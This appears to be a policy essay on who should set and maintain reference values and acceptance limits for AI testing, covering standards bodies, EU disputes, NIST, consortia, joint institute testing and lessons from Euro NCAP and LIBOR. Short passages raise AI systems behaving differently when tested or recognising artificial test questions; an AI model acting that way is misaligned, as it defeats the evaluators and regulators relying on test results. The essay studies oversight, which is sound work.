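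Hidden tests make it harder to train towards the answers, which is why MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret. But outsiders can't check a hidden test for faults. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also receives every question a tester sends, so the questions become less secret with use. The organiser can replace them regularly, but somebody has to keep paying for this. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a rise from 80% to 84% might not mean that the system improved. Repeating some old questions each time would show whether the system or the test had changed, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

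Using several measures at once helps most when improving the score on one can worsen the score on another. A chatbot that refused every request would give no harmful answers, so a safety test should also count how many harmless requests it refuses. But more measures also produce more false alarms. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent measures through bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A standard could make up for this with longer tests or slightly looser limits, but it shouldn't let developers choose which results to publish, because they would choose the best ones.

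Random checks after release are the best way to catch systems that behave differently in tests, as the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars showed. An inspector could open ordinary accounts and ask a chatbot the kinds of questions real users ask. Finding rare failures would take many conversations. The inspector would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations. A model might also detect that the inspector's questions are artificial. Records of real conversations avoid that problem, but they contain private information, and users may not want an inspector to read them.

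Regulators can also compare scores with incident records. If hospitals that use the best-scoring triage tools miss as many emergencies as the others, the score isn't measuring what matters. The comparison works badly when companies report different shares of their incidents. Suppose one vendor's tool causes 80 incidents a year and half are reported, while a similar-sized rival's tool causes 100 and a tenth are reported. The records would show 40 incidents for the safer tool and 10 for the more dangerous one. Incident records also come too late for a new product, and they contain almost nothing about the rarest and worst dangers, such as biological attacks.

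Penalties for misreporting deter deliberate cheating only if someone is likely to discover it. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in the United States in 2017. New York's maximum fine for hiring tools is $547,500 for a single violation that continues for a year. The city found one problem where state auditors found at least 17. If it caught one violation in 17, an employer could expect to pay about $32,000 for a year-long violation. Many employers would rather pay that than publish evidence of discrimination.

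Fining organisations for false or missing reports, rather than for low scores, would avoid giving them another reason to hide poor results, provided the law states clearly who must report and how to run the test. Without an agreed test method, a regulator will struggle to prove that a flattering score is false.

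## Who has the standing to set reference values?

Before a regulator can call a score false, somebody has to specify the test method and somebody, possibly someone else, has to decide which score is good enough.

Whoever sets a measurement reference mainly needs expertise, and enough independence that nobody suspects them of picking a convenient one. An acceptance limit determines how much harm some people must bear for other people's benefit, so whoever sets it should also answer to the public. They need the power to enforce it, or developers can ignore it. Both kinds of reference value go out of date, sometimes within months.

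Five kinds of organisation could do the work. The table rates them roughly.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence from developers | Democratic authority | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and regulators | Limited | High, apart from lobbying | High | Slow | High |
| Standards bodies | High on settled subjects | Mixed | Low | Slow | Only through laws or contracts |
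| Government institutes | High | Fairly high | Indirect | Fairly fast | Little or none |
| Industry consortia | High | Low | None | Fast | Only over their own labels |
| Developers | Highest | None | None | Fastest | Only over their own products |

### Legislatures and regulators

Legislators and regulators have the best claim to set acceptance limits, because voters can remove legislators who tolerate too much harm and regulators can fine companies. Their main weaknesses are that few of them know enough about AI to write a test and that statutes are slow to amend. American states have dealt with this by defining the disasters they want to prevent and leaving most of the rest to developers.

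California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to one of several kinds of disaster. It must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A legislator can defend those numbers without knowing how to test a model. Each large developer then chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and publishes them in a framework.

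An acceptance limit needs both a severity and a probability, and California's definition sets only the severity. The word "material" rules out trivial risks, but the law attaches no number to it. One developer could publish a framework that accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and another could publish one that accepts 1 in 10 million. If ten developers each accepted 1 in 1,000, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 1% a year. At 1 in 10 million each, it would be about one in a million.

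New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois goes further and requires yearly independent audits from 2028. If auditors use the developer's own framework as the standard, they can check whether the developer followed it, but not whether it is strict enough.

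Legislators also disagree about who should be allowed to evaluate models. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

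Licensing evaluators would let the government turn away those who lack the skills or depend on one developer for their income. It would also give the licensing office influence over test methods, since the office would have to decide what counts as a competent evaluation. But few organisations can test a frontier model at all, so a slow office could leave developers waiting. A politicised office could also refuse licences to evaluators whose findings it disliked.

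### What 50 experts said about standards bodies

The usual way to supply the missing expertise is to refer to a technical standard. To see how well this works for AI, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. People who write standards tend to want more of them, so the researchers included people who use standards and people at rival organisations. One interviewee said that to some standards-makers "everything looks like a nail". The researchers chose the experts for variety, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common each view is.

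The experts saw several strengths in standards bodies. Governments and industry trust their procedures, and the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. But the interviews revealed four problems.

AI companies gain little from sharing a fairness standard, unlike railway companies, which need a common gauge to use each other's tracks. Most AI companies therefore won't adopt one unless a law, a customer or their reputation gives them a reason. In some industries, a dominant buyer can make its suppliers get certified, but AI has so many kinds of customer that few have this power. A model's certificate may also lose its value soon after the model is updated.

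Standards bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds. An ISO/IEC report on bias treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and doesn't deal with fairness directly. This makes agreement easier, but it also means the committee never has to decide whose errors matter most. Laws also differ between countries, and one interviewee said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

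Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries have too little influence over standards. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, but a multinational can try to influence several votes by placing staff on several national committees, which a charity with only one expert cannot do.

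An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, so a standard that named a coding benchmark such as SWE-Bench Pro could be out of date before it was published.

It is hard for standards committees to be inclusive, fast and resistant to company influence all at once. Committees that admitted more people became slower, because new members reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Fast-track procedures save time but allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the standards they want. Large technology companies also behave differently from one another. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent from the standards bodies and preferred faster organisations.

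### Settled and fast-moving issues

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is fairly settled, such as how a company should manage risk. Consortia and government institutes would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models. A standard could require developers to test chatbots for harmful answers and to repeat the tests after an update. MLCommons could then supply the prompts and replace them when they were no longer useful, without revising the standard.

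They also considered replacing standards bodies altogether. This happened with the internet, where ISO lost out to newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed their equipment to work together, which gave them a reason to write good standards. AI companies have much less reason to agree on strict rules that mainly protect other people. Existing standards bodies also have certification schemes and working relationships with governments.

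The proposed partnerships are uneven so far. MLCommons has a formal link with the ISO and IEC committee, but links between standards bodies and government AI institutes appear weak.

This division of labour is sensible for test methods and measurement references. It is less convincing for acceptance limits, because it sorts issues by how fast they change, and a fast-moving issue can also be a question of values. For example, under the proposal, a consortium funded by AI companies could decide at what point a model's help with cyber attacks should trigger safeguards, though it has even less standing to decide this than a standards body. It would be better to let specialists change the test quickly while a public authority keeps control of the limit.

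### The European dispute

Europe has gone furthest in giving legal force to the work of standards bodies, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat that work as private. The first came in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which an Irish builder sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because the standard was part of EU law. It also said the European Commission must subject the drafting of such standards to "detailed monitoring".

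In the second, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused two non-profits' request for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that people should also be able to see who writes the standards. Its press release *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that harmonised standards previously covered matters such as machine safety and chemicals in toys. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights and fairness. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group argued that technology companies were writing the rules for their own products in private.

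Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Kroet (2025) gives the same figure in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. In its questions to the European Commission, printed in the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%.

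In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and balance the membership better. The Commission had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produced. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she found this position hard to reconcile with the rulings.

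### What the Commission can control

The European Commission explained its role more fully in February 2026. It chooses which standards to request and cite, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months. Seven of its officials observe the committee and explain the law, but they have no vote and don't draft standards. After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

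The Commission has used some of these powers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. It also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the AI Act's standard for quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act.

The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows EU procedure and matches the law. This restriction matters most for acceptance limits. If a committee set a minimum sensitivity of 85% for triage tools, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard only by arguing that 85% was not "appropriate", and the AI Act contains no number to support that argument.

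The AI Act also lets the Commission write the rules itself by adopting "common specifications", which are technical requirements that would replace missing or inadequate standards. In February the Commission had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### Who sits on the committee

Nobody outside the committee can check the Observatory's count. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, members must not reveal other participants' names or affiliations without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes.

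The Commission had no official figures either, but it cited a questionnaire that one of the committee's own groups ran in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, whereas the Observatory had found that companies and consultancies were the majority.

Consultants may explain part of the contradiction. If the Observatory counted a self-employed consultant as corporate and the questionnaire counted the same person as independent, the two counts could differ without either being dishonest. Moving eight of the 143 members from one category to the other would reverse the Observatory's majority. A consultant's client list would show which category fits better, but members don't have to disclose it.

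Membership figures are also a poor guide to who does the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small businesses, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's work on inclusiveness. The EU helps to fund such groups. Its average yearly grants for all their standards work range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

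### Whether the drafting should be public

The Commission defended the confidentiality by arguing that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of members, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It also thinks disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on such documents.

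The Commission may be right about the law, but its argument doesn't help people who want to influence a standard. By the time the Official Journal cites the standard, the committee has already made its choices. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they can't see which company proposed a clause or which alternatives the committee rejected.

The Observatory also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to exclude them, but it hardly counts against naming them, since a company's engineer could stay on the committee while a public list showed who paid for their time.

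The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. The decision was dated 25 November and announced two days later. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which it is free to decline.

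The decision clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't settle whether a private committee should have this much power. In the opening letter, Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make both technical and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to them. When a committee writes a limit into a standard, private experts make the political choice, but leaving the limit out, as the risk-management draft does, passes that choice to each provider.

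Critics have proposed two remedies. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), wants the law to list subjects that standards may not decide, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a public benchmarking institute to take up questions that the committee avoids or answers badly. BEUC's proposal would protect legislators' authority but not give them the expertise to use it. A benchmarking institute could supply that expertise, provided somebody with democratic authority approved its limits.

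### Government institutes

The United States already has a public body that specialises in measurement: NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. For example, it sells jars of peanut butter whose composition it has measured precisely, as a reference that food laboratories can use to check their instruments. A laboratory can use a jar to check whether its fat reading is right, but people still have to decide how much fat to eat.

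NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 helps organisations identify and measure risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an organisation that follows it still has to choose its own limits.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told CAISI to develop voluntary guidelines, make testing agreements with companies, and evaluate AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. It also told CAISI to resist foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome for American companies. CAISI can therefore bring technical staff and government knowledge of security threats to a test, but its mandate doesn't let it require companies to take part.

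A government institute may be independent of developers but not of the government. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. A change of president can therefore alter which risks an official framework covers, even without new evidence about them. The Justice Department's opinion against the Uniform Guidelines had a similar effect on the 0.8 limit in hiring.

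Such shifts are easier to defend for acceptance limits than for measurement references. If voters elect a government that tolerates more risk, the limits can reasonably change. But the share of a chatbot's answers that contain a false claim about vaccines doesn't depend on who is president, and if an institute stops measuring it, voters who care about it lose the evidence. Many countries protect the technical independence of their statistical offices by law, and similar protection would suit an institute that maintained AI measurement references.

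### Consortia and developers

Industry consortia are faster than standards bodies and work more closely with the companies that build the most advanced models, but the consortia's membership and funding limit what they can credibly decide.

The Frontier Model Forum has the narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It admits only companies that develop frontier models, and its members fund it. They know more than almost anyone about how such models behave, and can share findings that none of them would publish. If they agreed on one threshold for cyber attacks, they would also reduce the pressure they put on each other to weaken their safeguards. But every member would gain from a lenient threshold, and the people an attack would harm have no vote. Developers outside the forum could also ignore the agreement.

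MLCommons, which defines grades for chatbots, had more than 125 members and affiliates by 2025, including chipmakers, software companies and universities. Chipmakers and universities have less to gain from a lenient grade than chatbot developers do. But developers whose products may receive a grade can also be members, and MLCommons relies partly on membership fees.

This matters more for the decision that "Good" means roughly as safe as a leading small open model than for the AILuminate prompts, which outside experts could compare with other tests. A government that adopted AILuminate could keep the prompts and scoring but choose its own limit.

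The number of consortia, institutes and standards bodies creates another difficulty. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees felt overwhelmed by the overlapping documents these bodies produce. A company can also choose the body whose requirements are most convenient. If one consortium required tests by skilled attackers and another accepted a fixed list of prompts, a developer with a fragile model would prefer the second.

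Developers have the most information and can act the fastest. A developer may know about a dangerous new ability months before any outsider can test for it, and it can delay the release the same day. Somebody has to set a provisional limit during those months, and often only the developer can. But a developer can also rewrite its limit when a model gets close to it, as Anthropic did with biological weapons. Developers' limits would be easier to trust if they expired after a fixed period unless a public authority confirmed them.

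### Licensed private verifiers

In 2019 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, which are meant to combine the authority of government with the speed of private companies. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the rules would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods.

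One of their examples is attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones. Suppose a government allows no more than one injury per million drone flights. One private regulator might test drones against altered images, and another might require a second sensor that the attack can't fool. If the drones under the first regulator caused 30 injuries in 10 million flights, three times the limit, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence. The government would set the limit and the private regulators would choose how to meet it, which fits what each is competent to do fairly well.

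SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Critics objected to giving companies legal protection before anyone knew whether the certificates meant much. A victim who sued might have had to overcome a certificate from a body that the developer had chosen and paid.

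Competition between verifiers could also lower standards, because a developer may prefer the least demanding one. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Many securities with the highest rating later failed. Having the government assign verifiers to developers would reduce this problem, but it would also remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve verification methods.

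The scheme is weakest for rare disasters. Ten million drone flights are enough to show that a verifier is doing a bad job, but biological attacks are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a perfect record for years by luck. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods instead of their results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

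## What keeping reference values current and trusted requires

Governments already judge physical measurement laboratories by their methods. A shopper who buys a kilogram of rice can't check the shop's scale, but an inspector has checked it against a metal weight, a laboratory has checked that weight against a more accurate one, and the comparisons lead back to a national institute that works from the definition of the kilogram. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes calibration as relating an instrument's output to a reference standard, and traceability as an unbroken chain of calibrations with an uncertainty stated at each stage.

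AI testing mostly lacks such chains. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the field has little metrology, the science of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that methods for assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Hospitals use ordinary measuring instruments only after calibration, and *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) calls for an equivalent rule for clinical AI.

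### What carries over from physical measurement

| Practice | Physical example | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A shop's scale traces back to the kilogram | A score traces back to a named version of a test | Fairness and safety have no unit at the end of the chain |
| Reference material | NIST's peanut butter, with a known fat content | An open model with a known score | A laboratory can measure the open model correctly and still mismeasure a chatbot with hidden filters |
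| Comparison between laboratories | Several laboratories measure the same object | Joint tests by government institutes | A company may update its model between two tests |
| Accreditation | An outside body checks a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 | The same standard can cover software testing | There are few agreed AI test methods to check a laboratory against |
| Stated uncertainty | A calibration certificate gives a margin of error | Some AI reports give a margin for chance | The margin usually leaves out the choice of prompt, software and judge |

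An open model makes a better reference than a physical object in one respect, because two laboratories with copies of its weights can confirm in minutes that the files are identical. The metal cylinder that defined the kilogram until 2019 drifted by about 50 micrograms relative to its official copies over a century. However, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because they store the weights less precisely. A reference model therefore needs fixed software and settings as well as fixed weights.

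The lack of a unit is a harder problem. Two laboratories that disagree about a weight can refer to the kilogram, but a better instrument won't show whether fairness should be measured by comparing false positive rates or false negative rates between groups. Secrecy also matters, because a chatbot may score higher once its developer has seen the test questions, whereas publishing a weighing procedure doesn't change what a bag of rice weighs.

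### How far government laboratories agreed

The best evidence on whether AI laboratories can reproduce each other's results comes from institutes in nine countries and the EU. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK coordinates the network.

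*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results of the first joint exercise. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B.

| Team | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
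| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the maths test, the teams' software differed in how it extracted the model's final answer and in how much space it gave the model for reasoning. The teams found these differences only by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. If a regulator had required a score of 95%, the model would have failed on Singapore's first result, passed on Singapore's corrected result, and still failed on the British result.

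The gap in reading scores came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The American approach measures roughly what a model can do with expert help, while the other measures what an ordinary user might get. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, so the stated margins of 0.3 and 0.4 points greatly understate the disagreement. Bisconti and Galisai want laboratories to report variation, and this should therefore include variation across reasonable prompts. They also want developers to supply a packaged test environment that others can rerun.

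The second exercise, in February 2025, covered two open models in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares human annotators with an AI model acting as judge. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the humans found 81 unacceptable. The AI judge found only 41, all of which the humans had also rejected. The tested model's violation rate was therefore 20% when people judged the answers and 10% when the AI did.

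People disagreed with each other too. An English and a French annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the steps were detailed enough to use. National law also affected the results. Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poetry. The Canadian evaluators considered these prompts invalid because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Teams can fix a parsing error by debugging code, but they need an agreed rule for how much detail makes an answer harmful.

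In July 2025 the network turned to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, which the institutes ran in nine languages. One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23–41%. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges rated the request as harmless. The better of the two agents passed about 46% of tasks on average. With only 156 tasks in a language, a score like that has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, not counting errors in the scoring.

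A separate part of the exercise, on cyber attacks, shows the value of a common baseline. The British, Australian and EU teams started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and the same computing budget, and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, but the choice of benchmark mattered a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, adds that the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

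These exercises were only partly laboratory comparisons. In a full comparison, every laboratory measures the same thing with its own equipment, as the three teams did in 2024. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role and found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise, although Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the institutes with the most control over the scoring were often not the best placed to notice its errors.

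Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the third. The network's output in 2026 has mostly been advice. In February it listed points its members agreed on, including that evaluations should be repeatable in principle. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. In July, members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces. Further guidance will focus on agents.

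The guidance tells evaluators to number the versions of their tests, keep full logs, and choose prompts using different questions from those used for the final score. Following it would probably have exposed the maths error sooner. It would not have removed the gap in reading scores, because under NAAIMES the strictness of common prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A standard that sets a limit would have to state that purpose.

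### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST runs the nearest thing AI has to a permanent public measuring service. According to NIST, it has tested face recognition since 1999, and in May 2024 it split the programme into one series on recognising people and another on analysing faces, for instance to estimate age. A developer submits its software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer never sees, so NIST can reuse them in later tests. NIST then publishes the error rates under the developer's name and a version number.

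In 2019 NIST published a study of how face recognition accuracy differs between demographic groups. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White faces.

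Even here, NIST chose the groups partly for convenience. The police photographs came with a record of race, but the other collections had only country of birth. For those collections, NIST therefore used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

NIST still reports both kinds of error by age, sex and race. The summary table in its *FRTE Demographics* is dated 5 March 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps in age estimation were narrowing among the newest algorithms in May 2026. In a test that imitates shops asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, the best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. A false positive means someone too young gets through.

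To compare algorithms, people often want one number for the gap between groups. Suppose an algorithm's false match rates for four groups are 1, 2, 4 and 32 per million. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest gives 32. The geometric mean of the rates is 4 (the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 32), and dividing the highest rate by that gives 8. The first ratio depends heavily on the lowest rate, which may be estimated from a handful of errors. NIST published a report on such summary measures in 2022, while ISO and IEC were drafting ISO/IEC 19795-10.

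That standard, published in 2024, sets requirements for measuring and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies between groups. Neither the standard nor NIST sets an acceptable gap, so an airport and a police force can apply different limits to the same figures.

### Euro NCAP's rising limits

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars up to five stars for safety, shows how an organisation can raise its requirements without surprising anyone. It announces changes years ahead and now revises its tests every three years, most recently in 2026. It has published crash results since 1997, and its members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, but no carmakers.

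In 2020 Euro NCAP made its side impact test harder. The trolley that imitates another car used to weigh 1,300 kg and hit the tested car at 50 km/h. The new trolley weighs 1,400 kg and travels at 60 km/h. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass times the square of speed, so the new trolley carries (1,400 ÷ 1,300) × (60 ÷ 50)² = 1.55 times as much energy. Carmakers had enough notice to design for the change.

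Euro NCAP's ratings also expire after six years. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005. It was still on sale in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars. The car was much the same, but the tests had become harder and now covered equipment it lacked. Fiat could still sell it because separate regulations set the legal minimum for cars. AI could similarly have a legal minimum that changes slowly and a voluntary rating whose standards rise faster.

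A grade tied to a shifting reference system requires only what current products achieve, rather than a level chosen by the rating body, as with Euro NCAP's stars. In MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a chatbot can earn Good in the category for weapons of mass destruction with up to 45.2% of its answers counted as violations. Nobody setting that limit from scratch would have chosen 45.2%, even though some of those answers may be false alarms.

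The car tests are an easier case than AI in one respect. Euro NCAP can publish its whole procedure, because a carmaker that designs for a published side-impact test at least makes the car safer in that kind of crash.

### How LIBOR went wrong

LIBOR was an interest rate that banks used as a reference value in contracts worth more than $300 trillion. Each working day, a panel of large banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. When the panel had 16 banks, the organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight, which was meant to stop any single bank from moving the result.

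Discarding the highest and lowest submissions did not stop a single bank from moving the average. Suppose 16 banks submitted rates in even steps from 3.00% to 3.15%. The middle eight, from 3.04% to 3.11%, average 3.075%. If the bank at 3.04% submits 3.20% instead, its figure is discarded, but the middle eight then run from 3.05% to 3.12% and average 3.085%. On a three-month contract for $10 billion, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

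The banks held many such contracts, and some traders asked colleagues to submit convenient figures. During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to submit low rates, because a high rate suggested that other banks considered them risky. In 2012 American and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million. It was hard to prove that a submission was false because each one was an opinion about a loan that might never take place. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of one trader, Tom Hayes, because the trial judge had not properly left it to the jury to decide whether the submissions were honest.

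Regulators eventually replaced dollar Libor with a rate calculated from actual overnight loans. This is a reason not to build AI reference values from developers' own scores, even if the scores are averaged after removing the extremes. The typical ranges planned for the European computer vision draft, for instance, would be open to the same kind of pressure if they came from figures developers chose to report.

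### What a maintaining body would have to do

A body that maintains reference values for AI would first have to keep its tests secret. NIST's arrangement works for face recognition, but frontier developers are unlikely to hand over their most valuable models. If the body has to send questions to a developer's servers, it should assume that they will leak. If it tested 30 models a year on 1,000 questions each and retired each question after three uses, it would need 10,000 new questions a year, costing $500,000 at $50 each. The body could still be open about its method. Canada's AI safety institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding details that could help attackers or spoil the test.

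New questions make old and new scores hard to compare, so each version of a test needs a version number and a way to convert its scores to the previous version's. The body could work out the conversion by running the same frozen reference models on both versions. If 20 models average 80% on version 1 and 74% on version 2, the new version is about six points harder, and a limit of 80% should become roughly 74%. Using these models is safer than repeating old questions, which may have leaked. The body would have to add newer models from time to time, because if every question is difficult for the whole set, its scores reveal little about differences between hard tests.

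Results also need expiry dates, and a major update to the system should end a result's validity early. A published schedule for limits, like Euro NCAP's, would give developers time to prepare. It might allow an election chatbot to get up to 5% of answers wrong in 2027 and 3% in 2028. The schedule would also need an emergency procedure, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability between planned revisions. A public authority should approve any changes, as with the original limits.

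Test scores also need checking against what happens in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face matches by March 2026. Police arrested one of those people, Porcha Woodruff, when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. No test of the software alone would have revealed that police would overlook this. A body maintaining reference values would need incident reports from organisations that use AI as well as those that build it.

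Limited access to models is another weak point. The American and British institutes had only a limited period to test OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Running separate tests was a sensible way to cover more risks in the time available, but it meant that neither institute checked the other's results. A body that has to certify results would need enough time for a second laboratory to repeat the most important tests, and would need to be told when the developer changes the model.

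Even a careful laboratory will make mistakes, as Singapore's first maths score shows. A developer that fails a secret test can't find such a mistake because it can't see the questions. It should be able to appeal to an independent reviewer, who can read the transcripts and order a second laboratory to repeat the test. People harmed by a system that passed should also be able to challenge the result, because otherwise appeals could only change results in developers' favour.

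Keeping reference values current requires funding every year. Adan and colleagues found that all 12 African evaluation projects they studied ran on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits from technology companies. A company can decline to renew its credits after an unwelcome finding, so evaluators may be careful about what they publish. Parliament could fund the body directly, or the government could collect a levy from developers in proportion to revenue. Under the levy, a developer would pay the same amount whether its model passed or failed, and could not take its money to a more lenient tester.

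### One world body, linked institutes or sector bodies

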